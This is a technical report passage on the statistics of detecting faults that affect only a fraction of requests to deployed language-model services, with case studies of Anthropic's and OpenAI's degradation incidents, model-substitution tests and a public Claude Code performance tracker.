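Logprob tracking cannot detect the fault from a single affected response, however strange that response looks. The permutation test compares the observed difference between the two groups with the differences produced by randomly shuffling responses between them. A single odd response among 20 falls into one group or the other in every shuffle, so every shuffle produces a difference of about the same size. Even if all affected responses differed from healthy ones in the same unmistakable way, a test with ten responses from each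 version and a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the 16% fault only about 13% of the time. It would raise an alarm for the 0.8% fault about 5% of the time, no more often than for a healthy model.

A larger sample helps only if the test can pick out the affected responses. At a rate of 0.8%, the 250 requests in the audit by Miao and colleagues would include two affected ones on average, but normal variation could easily produce two unusual choices among 250. A test that compares whole samples can miss even a much higher rate. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that Model Equality Testing, adjusted to tolerate legitimate differences in settings, had zero power with 200 requests when a provider sent 10% of them to another model.

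## What changes when only a fraction of requests is affected?

When a fault affects only some requests, the deployed system is a mixture of a healthy version and a faulty one. Tests that compare whole samples have trouble detecting the fault because healthy responses far outnumber affected ones. A test that counts unusual responses can detect it with far fewer requests, but only if the affected responses are unusual enough.

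### Why averages dilute a fault

Suppose each request meets the faulty version with probability ρ, independently of the others. If P is the distribution of outputs from the healthy version and R the distribution from the faulty one, the deployed system has the distribution

**Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR.**

When a fault affects a fraction ρ of requests, the average of any measurement moves only ρ times as far as it would if the fault affected every request. The noise hardly changes, so the number of responses needed to detect the fault grows as 1/ρ², as it does for the pass rate.

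Counting extreme responses avoids much of this dilution. Suppose each response gets a score for how odd it is, and the scores of healthy responses follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Only about 1 in 740 healthy responses scores above 3. If the scores of affected responses have the same spread but a mean of 4, 84% of them are above 3, so even a few affected responses noticeably raise the count.

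The table gives the approximate number of responses each test needs for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, assuming the tester knows the healthy distribution exactly.

| Perturbation rate | Mean score of affected responses | Testing the average | Counting scores above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1 | 97,000 | 296,000 |
| 0.8% | 2 | 24,000 | 7,400 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 6,300 | 530 |
| 16% | 1 | 250 | 1,400 |
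| 16% | 2 | 71 | 110 |
| 16% | 4 | 24 | 12 |

Counting the responses that pass the cutoff works best for a rare fault that makes responses very odd. Averaging the scores is better when affected responses are only slightly odd, because few of them pass the cutoff. At a mean score of 2, counting is better for the rarer fault and averaging is better for the more common one.

A pass-or-fail grade gives no such advantage, because the healthy model in the running example already fails 40% of tasks and no result is more extreme than a fail. To count extreme responses, a tester needs a finer score, such as the probability that a trusted copy of the model assigns to the response.

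### The detection boundary

The mathematician Yuri Ingster worked out how far a few affected values must stand out before any test can find them. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, restate the result for bell-curve scores like those above. They write the perturbation rate as ρ = n^(−β), where n is the number of responses, and the mean score of the affected responses as μ = √(2r × ln n). A larger β means a rarer fault, and a larger r means a more visible one. Detection is possible in large samples if r exceeds

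- β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between ¾ and 1.

This limit is called the detection boundary. As n grows, the error rates of the best test shrink to zero above the boundary, while below it even the best test becomes no better than guessing.

For 10,000 responses, the formulas give these values:

| Affected responses out of 10,000 | Mean score at the boundary |
|---|---|
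| 80 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| Close to 1 | 4.3 |

The boundary starts at β = ½, where √n responses are affected (100 out of 10,000). The noise in a sum of n scores is also about √n, so a smaller number of modestly odd responses can't be distinguished from it. At β = 1, only one response is affected, and its score has to exceed the highest score expected from 10,000 healthy responses, around 4.

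These values describe a limit for very large samples, and real tests need a stronger signal. When 80 of 10,000 responses are affected, a test that counts scores above 3 reaches 80% power only if the affected responses have a mean score of about 1.9, nearly three times the value at the boundary.

### Higher criticism

A tester usually doesn't know ρ or μ, so they don't know the best cutoff. Donoho and Jin solve this with higher criticism, which tries many cutoffs. The name comes from a story by the statistician John Tukey, in which a young researcher runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is surprisingly high.

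Applied to responses, the method has four steps:

1. Convert each response's score to a p-value, the probability that a healthy response would score at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. At each p-value p, take the share of responses with a p-value that small or smaller, subtract p, and divide by the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n).
4. Take the largest result over the smaller half of the p-values, and raise the alarm if it exceeds a limit found by simulating healthy data.

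Donoho and Jin prove that higher criticism works everywhere above the detection boundary, even when the effect's rarity and strength are unknown. If the fault is very rare (β above ¾), a test of the single highest score works just as well in large samples. When β is between ½ and ¾, that simpler test misses some effects that higher criticism can find.

They also show that the best cutoff can lie well beyond the typical affected score. For weak effects in very large samples, it is at 2μ, because healthy scores become rare faster than affected ones as the cutoff rises. The pattern is milder in the example above, where affected responses have a mean score of 2 and ρ is 0.8%. There, a cutoff of 2 requires about 9,900 responses, and a cutoff of 3 requires 7,400.

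In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2014) simulated sets of a million scores in which 0.1% had a mean of 2. Higher criticism clearly separated these from healthy sets, whereas a test of the average would detect only about 64% of them. The smallest p-values can make the method unstable, so Donoho and Jin recommend ignoring any below 1/n, where n is the number of scores. For 1,000 scores and a 5% false-alarm rate, this lowers the alarm limit from 4.77 to 3.17, which makes the test more sensitive to effects in the remaining p-values.

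Scores from language models may not follow a bell curve. Cai and Wu (2012) extended the boundary and the method's optimality to a broad class of other distributions in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*. But *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) notes that a related method, the Berk–Jones statistic, seems to do better in samples of realistic size. All these methods need p-values that are accurate far into the tail of the healthy distribution.

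### What a rare-fault test costs in practice

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) applies the idea to resellers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. Its method, IRIS, prompts the service for random digits or coin flips. Models are poor at producing random sequences, and each has its own biases. A classifier scores how unusual each answer is for the advertised model, and the test counts the answers that score above a cutoff.

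They prove that the number of requests needed for detection grows only with 1/ρ if the substitute's answers are distinctive enough, as with the distinctive errors discussed earlier, and with 1/ρ² otherwise. Their experiments on 17 models showed both patterns. For the median pair of clearly different models, detection took about 64 requests at a substitution rate of 5%, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. When the substitute was the same model at a slightly different temperature, 256 requests were not enough to detect it reliably at any substitution rate.

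This approach needs fewer test requests but a larger healthy sample. Suppose a tester wants to raise the alarm at a single extreme response among m requests, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The probability that a healthy response is that extreme must then be below 0.05/m. If none of N healthy responses is that extreme, the tester can conclude by the rule of three only that the probability is below about 3/N, so N must be at least 60 × m. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 1,000 healthy responses are enough for a test of 16 requests, and 10,000 for one of 166. Finding a perfectly distinctive error at ρ = 0.8% would take 200 requests, so the tester needs about 12,000 healthy responses. A company can reuse these for later tests as long as the baseline stays the same.

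The count can also estimate the perturbation rate. If a share a of healthy responses and a share q of affected ones exceed the cutoff, and the deployed system shows a share f, then

**ρ ≈ (f − a) / (q − a).**

In the bell-curve example with a mean score of 4, a is 0.135% and q is 84%. If 10 of 1,000 responses score above 3, the estimated rate is about 1%. A tester who has never seen the fault doesn't know q, but can set it to 1 to get a lower estimate, here about 0.9%.

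### Counting surprising text

*API-TAIL*, published by the company TokenRhythm in October 2026, uses ordinary prompts and looks for responses that would surprise the advertised model. The tester needs a copy of that model, but the service only has to return text. The test has four steps:

1. **Score each response.** The copy reads the response and gives each token a surprise value, the negative logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. The test subtracts the surprise that the model would expect at each position, adds up the differences, and divides by their standard deviation. A typical response scores near 0.
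2. **Align the temperature.** An honest provider may use a different temperature, which makes all responses more or less surprising. The test tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and uses the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero.
3. **Count the responses that still score above 3.**
4. **Compare the count with a threshold.** The researchers generated healthy responses under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, numerical precision, system prompts and penalties for repetition. For each configuration, they found the count that 95% of simulated tests stayed at or below. The threshold is the highest of these counts.

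Alignment matters because a fault that affects only a few requests barely changes the best-fitting temperature, so the affected responses still look unusual at that temperature. Without alignment, the threshold had to allow for every legitimate temperature at once, and power fell to zero in three of the four experimental settings.

The main experiments tested services that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The table shows the power for four of the Qwen model's substitutes. Short answers had up to 30 tokens. Long answers had up to 400 and used the provider's default settings.

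| Substitute | Answers | ρ = 5%, 200 requests | ρ = 10%, 200 requests | ρ = 25%, 200 requests | ρ = 10%, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an unrelated model | Short | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | Short | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | Short | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.6-27B on its developer's platform | Long | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

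Detection depends on both the fraction of requests affected and how distinguishable the affected responses are. The test detected the unrelated model at a rate of 5% about as often as it detected the previous release at 25%. Doubling the number of requests helped with the previous release on short answers, but not with long answers from its deployment on the developer's platform, which stayed nearly undetectable even at a rate of 25%. The same release from another provider was much easier to detect in long answers, with a power of 0.69 at a rate of 10%, so detection also depends on how a model is served.

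Low rates are hard to detect because the test raises an alarm only when enough responses score above 3. If healthy scores followed a normal distribution, only 0.27 of 200 short answers would score that high on average. Some legitimate configurations produced many more, so the Qwen threshold was 7, and an alarm required at least eight. At a rate of 5%, only about ten of the 200 requests are affected, so most of them have to score above 3. At 0.8%, fewer than two are affected, and the test has almost no chance of detecting the change.

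A company that tests its own service knows which settings it intended to use, so it could calibrate the test on those alone and would probably get a lower threshold. An outside tester cannot safely narrow the calibration this way. When the researchers left out the configurations with repetition penalties, the test falsely flagged the Qwen developer's own service 27% of the time.

With all configurations included, the false-alarm rate on 26 honest endpoints was at most 6.9%. Another service, which added its own system prompt, set off the alarm in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% of tests with long ones.

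The power figures come from simulations that mixed responses from the substitutes with responses from a local copy of the advertised model, so a real service that mixes models may be easier or harder to detect. The test would also miss a fault that produced wrong answers in unsurprising words.

### Mixing in a compressed copy

Compression is hard to detect when only some requests go to the compressed model, because it changes many responses slightly but makes few stand out. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied a provider that sends a random share of requests to an 8-bit copy of the advertised model. They applied Model Equality Testing to stored responses from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. For each share, they ran 100 simulated tests at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

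When 20% of the responses came from the 8-bit copy, the power fell to about 5%, so the test was no more likely to flag the mixture than to flag a healthy model. With smaller models, the power was usually close to 5% even when every response came from the copy.

Counting unusual responses would probably not have helped. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell original models from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 responses from each version. The classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. The same kind of classifier can tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy.

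A mixture that is hard to detect may also do little harm. In experiments by Kübler and colleagues, an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost 0.61 points. If such a copy served 20% of requests, the overall score would drop by about 0.12 points. But a misrouting fault that lowers the score by 30 points on the requests it affects would lower the overall score by 6 points at the same rate.

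### When affected requests come in clusters

The calculations so far assume that each request meets the fault independently. Many services keep a user on the same server for a whole session, as happened in Anthropic's 2025 incident, so if that server is faulty, all the user's requests in that session are affected. A thousand such requests therefore provide less information than the same number of independent requests would.

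Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC**

Here m is the number of requests in each cluster, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how alike two requests in the same cluster are. The ICC is 0 if they are no more alike than two requests chosen at random and 1 if they always have the same result. The effective sample size is the number of requests divided by the design effect.

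Suppose a tester sends 1,000 requests in 50 sessions of 20, and each session stays on one server. The requests in a session are then either all affected or all unaffected, so the intraclass correlation for being affected is 1, the design effect is 20, and the effective sample size is 50. At a perturbation rate of ρ = 0.8%, 1,000 independent requests would almost certainly include an affected one, but the 50 sessions have only a 33% chance of doing so, and a search for a distinctive error therefore loses most of its power.

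Clustering reduces the power of a pass-rate test less, because most of the variation in passes and fails is unrelated to the fault. For the fault that affects 16% of requests with a severity of 30 points, the ICC of the pass-or-fail results is about 0.05. With 20 requests per session, the design effect is about 1.9. With 1,000 tasks per run, the test's power falls only from 71% to about 67%, since the baseline run and the alarm threshold don't change.

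Very large clusters are a bigger problem. If all 1,000 tasks go to the same server, there is a 16% chance that the fault affects every task, in which case the test easily detects it. Otherwise the test measures a healthy model and any alarm is false, so the total chance of an alarm is about 20%. Adding more tasks on the same server would not help, so the tester has to start new sessions or test each group of servers separately.

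Zhang and colleagues simulated clustered routing with 80 requests, 30% of which went to another model. The power was 1.00 with independent requests, 0.97 when the routing switched every 4 requests on average, and 0.77 when it switched every 16. The false-alarm rate didn't rise, because a healthy service has no affected clusters. But the intervals around the estimated rate became far too narrow. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92% of the time with independent requests and 35% with the largest clusters.

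One remedy is to treat each cluster as a single observation. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) tests resellers with obscure factual questions that the advertised model always answers the same way, sometimes wrongly. It puts up to ten questions in each request, so the same model answers all of them. Its test for partial substitution checks only whether the share of unexpected answers in each request rose or fell, so dependence between answers within a request does not distort the result.

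### Measuring an evaluation's own detection threshold

Formulas for the detection threshold rest on assumptions about independence and severity that may not hold for a particular evaluation. A tester can measure the threshold directly by mixing stored responses at known rates:

1. Run the evaluation's tasks on a healthy version and on a deliberately degraded one, and store the graded responses. Store a separate healthy run as the baseline.
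2. Choose a perturbation rate. For each task, use the degraded response with that probability and the healthy response otherwise. If the real service keeps users on one server, make this choice once per session.
3. Apply the planned test to the mixture and record whether it raises an alarm.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The share of alarms is the power at that rate.
5. Do the same for other rates, including 0, which gives the false-alarm rate.
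6. Plot power against ρ and read off the rate at which it reaches 80%.

For the running example with 1,000 tasks per run, the sample-size formula predicts this curve:

| Perturbation rate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 0.8% | 6% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 16% | 71% |
| 20% | 86% |
| 30% | 99% |

The predicted threshold is about 18%. If the measured curve rises more slowly than predicted, the tasks may be correlated or the fault may be milder than assumed. If the test raises an alarm well over 5% of the time when no requests are affected, the alarm rule is wrong, and the rest of the curve overstates how well the test detects the fault.

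Fang and colleagues measured such curves for eight pairs of models, simulating 10,000 mixtures at every whole percentage. They defined the threshold as the lowest rate at which power reached 95%. When they asked each question twice, it ranged from 15% to 55% across the pairs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the advertised model and GLM-5 as the substitute, the threshold was 75% with one round of questions and 55% with two. For the three other pairs in the same class, the second round lowered it from 34% to 23%, 35% to 22% and 42% to 34%. Under the 1/ρ² law, doubling the data should divide the threshold by about 1.4. In these four pairs, the second round divided it by 1.2 to 1.6.

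Simulating more mixtures makes the curve smoother but adds no new responses. If the stored responses happen to be unusually easy to tell apart, the measured threshold will be too low in every simulation. A tester can account for this uncertainty by storing several responses to each task and drawing the tasks at random in each simulation.

Power is particularly hard to estimate from a small set of stored responses. Zhang and colleagues used about 33 responses per calibration to choose how many requests each pair of models needed for 90% power. On separate responses, the average power was 73%, and only 18% of the pairs reached 90%. A tester should therefore set the alarm rule on one part of the stored data and measure the power on another.

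The result also applies only to the kind of fault in the mixture, so a company could measure separate curves for misrouted requests, compressed copies and corrupted tokens. If a fault affects only long documents, the mixture should use degraded responses only for tasks with long documents. An evaluation without such tasks will show a flat curve, so the company will know before deployment that the evaluation cannot detect that fault.

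## What did evaluations miss in real incidents?

An evaluation can miss a fault because the fault affects too few requests or does too little harm on the test tasks. Running more tasks helps in both cases. It doesn't help if the fault affects only a kind of work the evaluation leaves out, or if the test requests go through a setup where the fault doesn't occur. The incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI have described cover all four reasons, but the companies often leave out the figures needed to tell which one applied.

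### Claude, August to September 2025

Users noticed these faults before Anthropic's tests detected them. Anthropic began receiving reports of worse answers in early August, but could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The reports persisted and grew more frequent, and in late August the company opened an investigation that found three overlapping faults.

| Fault | Models and dates | Published perturbation rate |
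|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from August 5, with a first fix on September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted tokens | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | None |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, late August to September 4; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | None |

The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a one-million-token context. Its low rate is enough to explain why evaluations missed it at first. Assuming a severity of 30 points, a 1,000-task evaluation in early August was hardly more likely to raise an alarm than the same evaluation of a healthy model.

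On August 29 a routine load-balancing change increased the perturbation rate, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. If the same evaluation had sent its requests through the faulty routing in that hour, it would have had a 71% chance of raising an alarm. Anthropic doesn't say whether its evaluation requests went through that routing. It later promised to run evaluations continuously on "true production systems" to catch such faults, which suggests that the earlier tests ran elsewhere or too seldom. The published facts don't show whether the tests missed the peak because of their setup, their timing or the fault being mild.

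The rate also depended on where customers bought access. On Amazon's Bedrock it peaked at 0.18%, and an evaluation would need about 10 million tasks per run to detect that rate at a severity of 30 points. On Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%, or four requests in a million.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The rate per request could have been much lower, because each user sends many requests. At a constant rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted, and someone who sent 200 would have an 80% chance. But the routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. Some heavy users therefore never encountered the fault while others encountered it repeatedly, which helps explain why users' reports contradicted each other.

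Sample size is a less convincing explanation for the corrupted tokens. A simple search can find the stray Thai or Chinese characters, and a sample of about 3,000 responses would probably have included at least one affected response even at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process only after the incident. Claude's ability to recover may have kept the severity low on the company's benchmarks. But the fault also produced obvious syntax errors in code, and without a published rate it's impossible to rule out that affected responses were very rare.

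The compiler bug appeared when Anthropic tried to fix an older one. Anthropic's TPU software calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the software into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. Parts of the calculation could then give different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens.

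This bug appeared only with some batch sizes and model configurations, but when it did, the method's results could be completely wrong. Its behavior also changed depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. An evaluation that ran at a different batch size from the live service could have missed the bug, no matter how many tasks it had. Anthropic doesn't give the batch sizes of its evaluations, so a low perturbation rate is also possible. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 after extensive investigation, but they rolled back the change there as a precaution.

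### Claude Code, March to April 2026

The incidents of spring 2026 arose in the product built around the model. Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to three changes, none of which affected its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Neither a test that sent requests straight to the API nor the output monitors described earlier would have found anything wrong.

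In the first change, on March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning as a deliberate tradeoff, and evaluations detected the effect. After complaints, the company made the setting easier to notice, but most users kept the default.

The second change contained a bug that the test setup hid. From March 26, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted the reasoning on every later turn of that session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself.

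An automated evaluation that starts each task in a new session and works without a long break never triggers this bug, so its perturbation rate is zero, whatever the rate among users. Anthropic's employees also had trouble reproducing the bug. An internal experiment with message queues interfered, and a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when employees tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10. The company has not published the share of sessions affected.

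The third change was the system prompt line that limited response length. It passed several weeks of tests before Anthropic released it on April 16. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

A low perturbation rate can't explain this miss, because the line accompanied every request that used the prompt. InfoQ (2026) attributes the miss to an overly narrow set of evaluations. The tests may also have been too small. At a pass rate of 60%, two independent runs need about 3,300 tasks each to detect a 3-point drop reliably, and a paired test in which 20% of items flip needs about 1,400. Anthropic gives neither the sizes of its evaluations nor the results of the earlier tests, so it's unclear whether the evaluations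 used the wrong tasks or too few.

The 3% figure is uncertain. If Anthropic ran 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless line would have had a 64% chance of producing at least one apparent drop. The company doesn't say how many it ran. Chance is a less likely explanation because the same evaluation showed the drop for two models, though the two results may share some noise if they used the same tasks. Removing the line was easy, so the company had little reason to wait for stronger evidence.

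### OpenAI's Codex, October 2025

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming agent, Codex. The complaints had increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15, 2025. The company's own use of the product and its main usage figures showed no immediate sign of a problem. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that a dedicated team found several small causes and some changes in how people used the product, but no single large cause.

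The clearest fault was a bug in constrained sampling, a technique that restricts which tokens the model can choose so that its output follows a required format. The bug could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence. In one example, an English explanation of some code ended in Korean. OpenAI believes the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

At that rate, a pass-rate test could not realistically have detected the bug. Even if every affected session had failed, the overall pass rate would have dropped by at most 0.15 points, and detecting a drop that small takes at least 1.3 million tasks per run. At a rate of 0.25%, a search for unexpected languages would have had an 80% chance of finding the bug within about 640 sessions, assuming every affected session contained an unexpected language.

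Low severity is a better explanation for the hardware problem. The team tested each type of hardware separately and noticed slightly worse results on some older machines. It also used details such as software version, time of day and serving hardware to train models that predicted whether users would keep using Codex. These models gave some support to the finding, and OpenAI removed the machines. Tibo doesn't report how much worse the machines performed or what share of requests they served, so the score drop across all users is unknown.

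Another problem appeared mainly in long sessions. When a conversation almost fills the model's context, Codex summarizes it and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. Evaluations confirmed that performance falls as the number of compactions in a session rises, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. Suppose compaction lowers the success rate by 10 points and the share of sessions using it rises from 10% to 20%. Overall success then falls by 1 point, even if the model and software stay the same. An evaluation with only short tasks can't detect this drop, and one that includes long tasks will also miss it if it keeps the old mix of short and long sessions.

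The team also compared versions of the Codex program, tested the effect of web search and reviewed two months of prompt changes. It concluded that neither web search nor the prompt changes had contributed to a regression. It found that the software had begun adding two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools, but decided that they were harmless. The report gives no sample sizes for these tests, so a reader can't tell how small a regression they could have detected.

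The test setup may also have contributed to the delay. During the investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as outside users, which implies that some had used a different one. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off for particular users. Each flag can create another version of the product, and tests on one version can easily miss a fault in another.

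OpenAI has said much less about two incidents in October 2026. The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), dated October 27, lists three affected parts of the API but gives no cause, perturbation rate or measure of the harm. OpenAI does not appear to have published a cause since. Pingoru's *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode* (2026) records a separate incident on October 13 that affected Codex and ChatGPT's Work mode. The early notices for that incident gave no cause either. "Degraded performance" on a status page can mean slow or failed responses as well as worse answers, so neither incident is a confirmed loss of quality.

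### Silent errors in open-source serving software

Open-source projects discuss their faults in public, so researchers can compare many of these faults. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 silent errors from the bug reports of two popular serving programs, 48 from vLLM and 42 from SGLang. In a silent error, the program returns a worse response than it should, without any warning.

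Among the 70 errors that developers had already resolved, the most common symptom was a lower benchmark score, at 43.8%. Other symptoms included nonsense, endless repetition and different answers from different setups.

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The serving program's general machinery | 30.6% |
| The code that defines a particular model | 25.5% |
| Low-level code for calculations on the chip | 24.5% |
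| Rounding, without any mistake in the logic | 19.4% |

The survey can't show how often evaluations miss a fault, because it includes only faults that somebody noticed and reported. Rare faults and those with mild effects are probably underrepresented. It does show that the cause can be hard to find even when the loss is large. When vLLM served Google's Gemma 3 model, the score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell by nearly 30%. If that means 30 percentage points, a few dozen tasks per run are enough to detect it. Yet Gu and colleagues report that developers took three months to find the cause. The software restricted every layer of the model to nearby text, when it should have restricted only five layers in every six.

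Ekka is a system that automates this search. It runs the same prompt through the faulty program and a trusted one, and records the output of each component along the way. An AI agent works out which components correspond and writes code to put their outputs into a comparable form. Ekka then calculates an error ratio for each pair:

**error ratio = (distance of the faulty program's output from the precise output) / (distance of the trusted program's output from the precise output)**

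The precise output comes from running the trusted program with 32-bit numbers, while both outputs under comparison use lower precision. The denominator therefore measures ordinary rounding error. A healthy component has a ratio near 1, and Ekka looks for the first component whose ratio rises above 1.5 and stays high. In the experiments, 99% of healthy pairs had ratios of 1.41 or less, while the faulty components had ratios from 3.13 to 1,094.

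On 17 known errors, Ekka ranked the right component among its top three candidates in 80% of single attempts, at about $30 per error. Developers also confirmed its diagnoses of four open errors. Gu and colleagues note that Ekka is less suitable for hardware faults and for bugs that depend on how requests overlap, because these don't produce the same discrepancy each time. It would probably have worked poorly on the compiler bug at Anthropic, whose effects changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

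### Marginlab's daily test of Claude Code

Marginlab, a company independent of the model providers, created a public tracker in response to Anthropic's 2025 incident. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker runs Claude Code on 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software problems. It uses the same command-line program that customers use, so it can detect faults in the product that a test of the model alone would miss.

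The tracker compares daily, weekly and monthly pass rates with a baseline. The table gives the tracker's published significance thresholds. The other two columns are calculated for a pass rate of about 60%, and the last column also uses a severity of 30 points.

| Runs | Change needed for significance | Drop detected with 80% power | Matching perturbation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.8 points | About 20 points | About 65% |
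| 350 | 4.8 points | About 7 points | About 23% |
| 1,400 | 2.3 points | About 3.4 points | About 11% |

A single day's result can reveal only a severe and widespread fault. Even the monthly figure would almost certainly miss misrouting at a rate of 0.8%. The system prompt change of April 2026 lasted about five days, or 250 runs. If it lowered the tracker's pass rate by 3 points, a test on exactly those runs would have had only about a 16% chance of detecting the drop.

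In late January 2026, Marginlab's tracker showed a fall from 58% to 54% over 655 runs and marked it as statistically significant. If the baseline is exactly 58%, the standard error is 1.9 points and the drop has a p-value of about 4%, just under the usual 5% threshold. But Marginlab had to estimate the baseline from earlier runs. If the baseline also came from 655 runs, the standard error rises to 2.7 points and the p-value to about 14%. The baseline would need more than 5,000 runs, or more than three months of daily testing, for the drop to remain significant.

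The published method doesn't seem to allow for this uncertainty. According to Marginlab's description of its test, quoted in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, the company calculates 95% confidence intervals for the daily, weekly and monthly pass rates and reports a significant difference in any of them. One commenter objected that it should calculate an interval for the difference between the old and new rates, since both are uncertain. The thresholds support this objection. The 13.8-point threshold for 50 runs is what the formula gives when the baseline is known exactly, and the thresholds for larger samples are slightly lower than the formula implies.

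Another commenter pointed out that the graph began on January 8 and asked whether results had been unusually good around then. If so, later results would tend to look worse even without a fault.

Repeated testing adds to the false alarms. With a two-sided 5% test, a model that hasn't degraded has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant drop on any one day. Over 30 independent days, the chance of at least one is about 53%. The weekly and monthly tests add to this chance, although their data overlap. Marginlab mentions no correction for repeated testing in the quoted description.

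A co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark inferred in the frontpage discussion that Marginlab runs the same 50 tasks every day. If so, differences in difficulty between tasks would affect the baseline and the later results equally. In the LeetCode study described earlier, these differences accounted for roughly three quarters of the variance for the median model. If the same were true here, the standard error would be about half as large, and the p-value would be about 0.4% even with a baseline of 655 runs. But harmless daily changes, such as server load, could make the true error larger. The overall pass rates aren't enough to determine the true error, but a permutation test on the results for each task would account for both the repeated tasks and the uncertain baseline.

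The same researcher recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. If all the runs were independent, even five runs a day would reduce the daily significance threshold to about 2.5 points.

An Anthropic engineer on the Claude Code team wrote in the discussion that an error in the program around the model appeared on January 26, during the period, and that the team removed it on January 28. This doesn't confirm the tracker's result, because three days of testing provide only about 150 of the 655 runs. The error would have had to lower the pass rate by about 17 points on those days to cause the whole 4-point drop. The engineer didn't say how much harm it did.

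The tracker also can't separate the effects of the model from those of Claude Code, the program that runs it. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes Marginlab as saying that it always uses the latest release of Claude Code. That matches what most customers experience, but a drop could come from either the model or the program. And if every task starts in a new session, the tracker would miss the bug that affected only sessions resumed after an hour.

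### User reports as a detection signal

User reports prompted the company investigations described above. Anthropic says that people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples allowed it to find and fix the 2026 faults. Users send far more requests than any evaluation does. They also use the live product, with their own long documents, old sessions and unusual settings, so they encounter faults that a test setup bypasses.

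Complaint counts are nevertheless a poor way to detect a small degradation. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, 40% of responses fail, and users report one failure in 1,000. A healthy service then receives about 400 reports a day, with a standard deviation of about 20. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests and raises their failure rate by 30 percentage points adds only 2.4 reports a day. Over a month it adds 72, which is less than the monthly standard deviation of about 110. If the same fault affected 16% of requests, it would add 48 reports a day and would probably be noticeable within a day or two.

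This resembles what happened in 2025, when the first complaints blended into normal feedback and then complaints rose sharply on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change. Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two because the change seemed routine. Even a clear rise in complaints isn't enough to identify the cause, especially when several faults overlap.

Complaints also depend on expectations. In the frontpage discussion, a developer of another AI product recalled announcing improvements that had not yet reached users, who immediately praised the return of the performance they had missed. The developer also suggested that a task may seem unchanged to a user even though the underlying project has become much more complex. Public discussion can prompt further reports, so a hundred complaints after a popular post are weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones.

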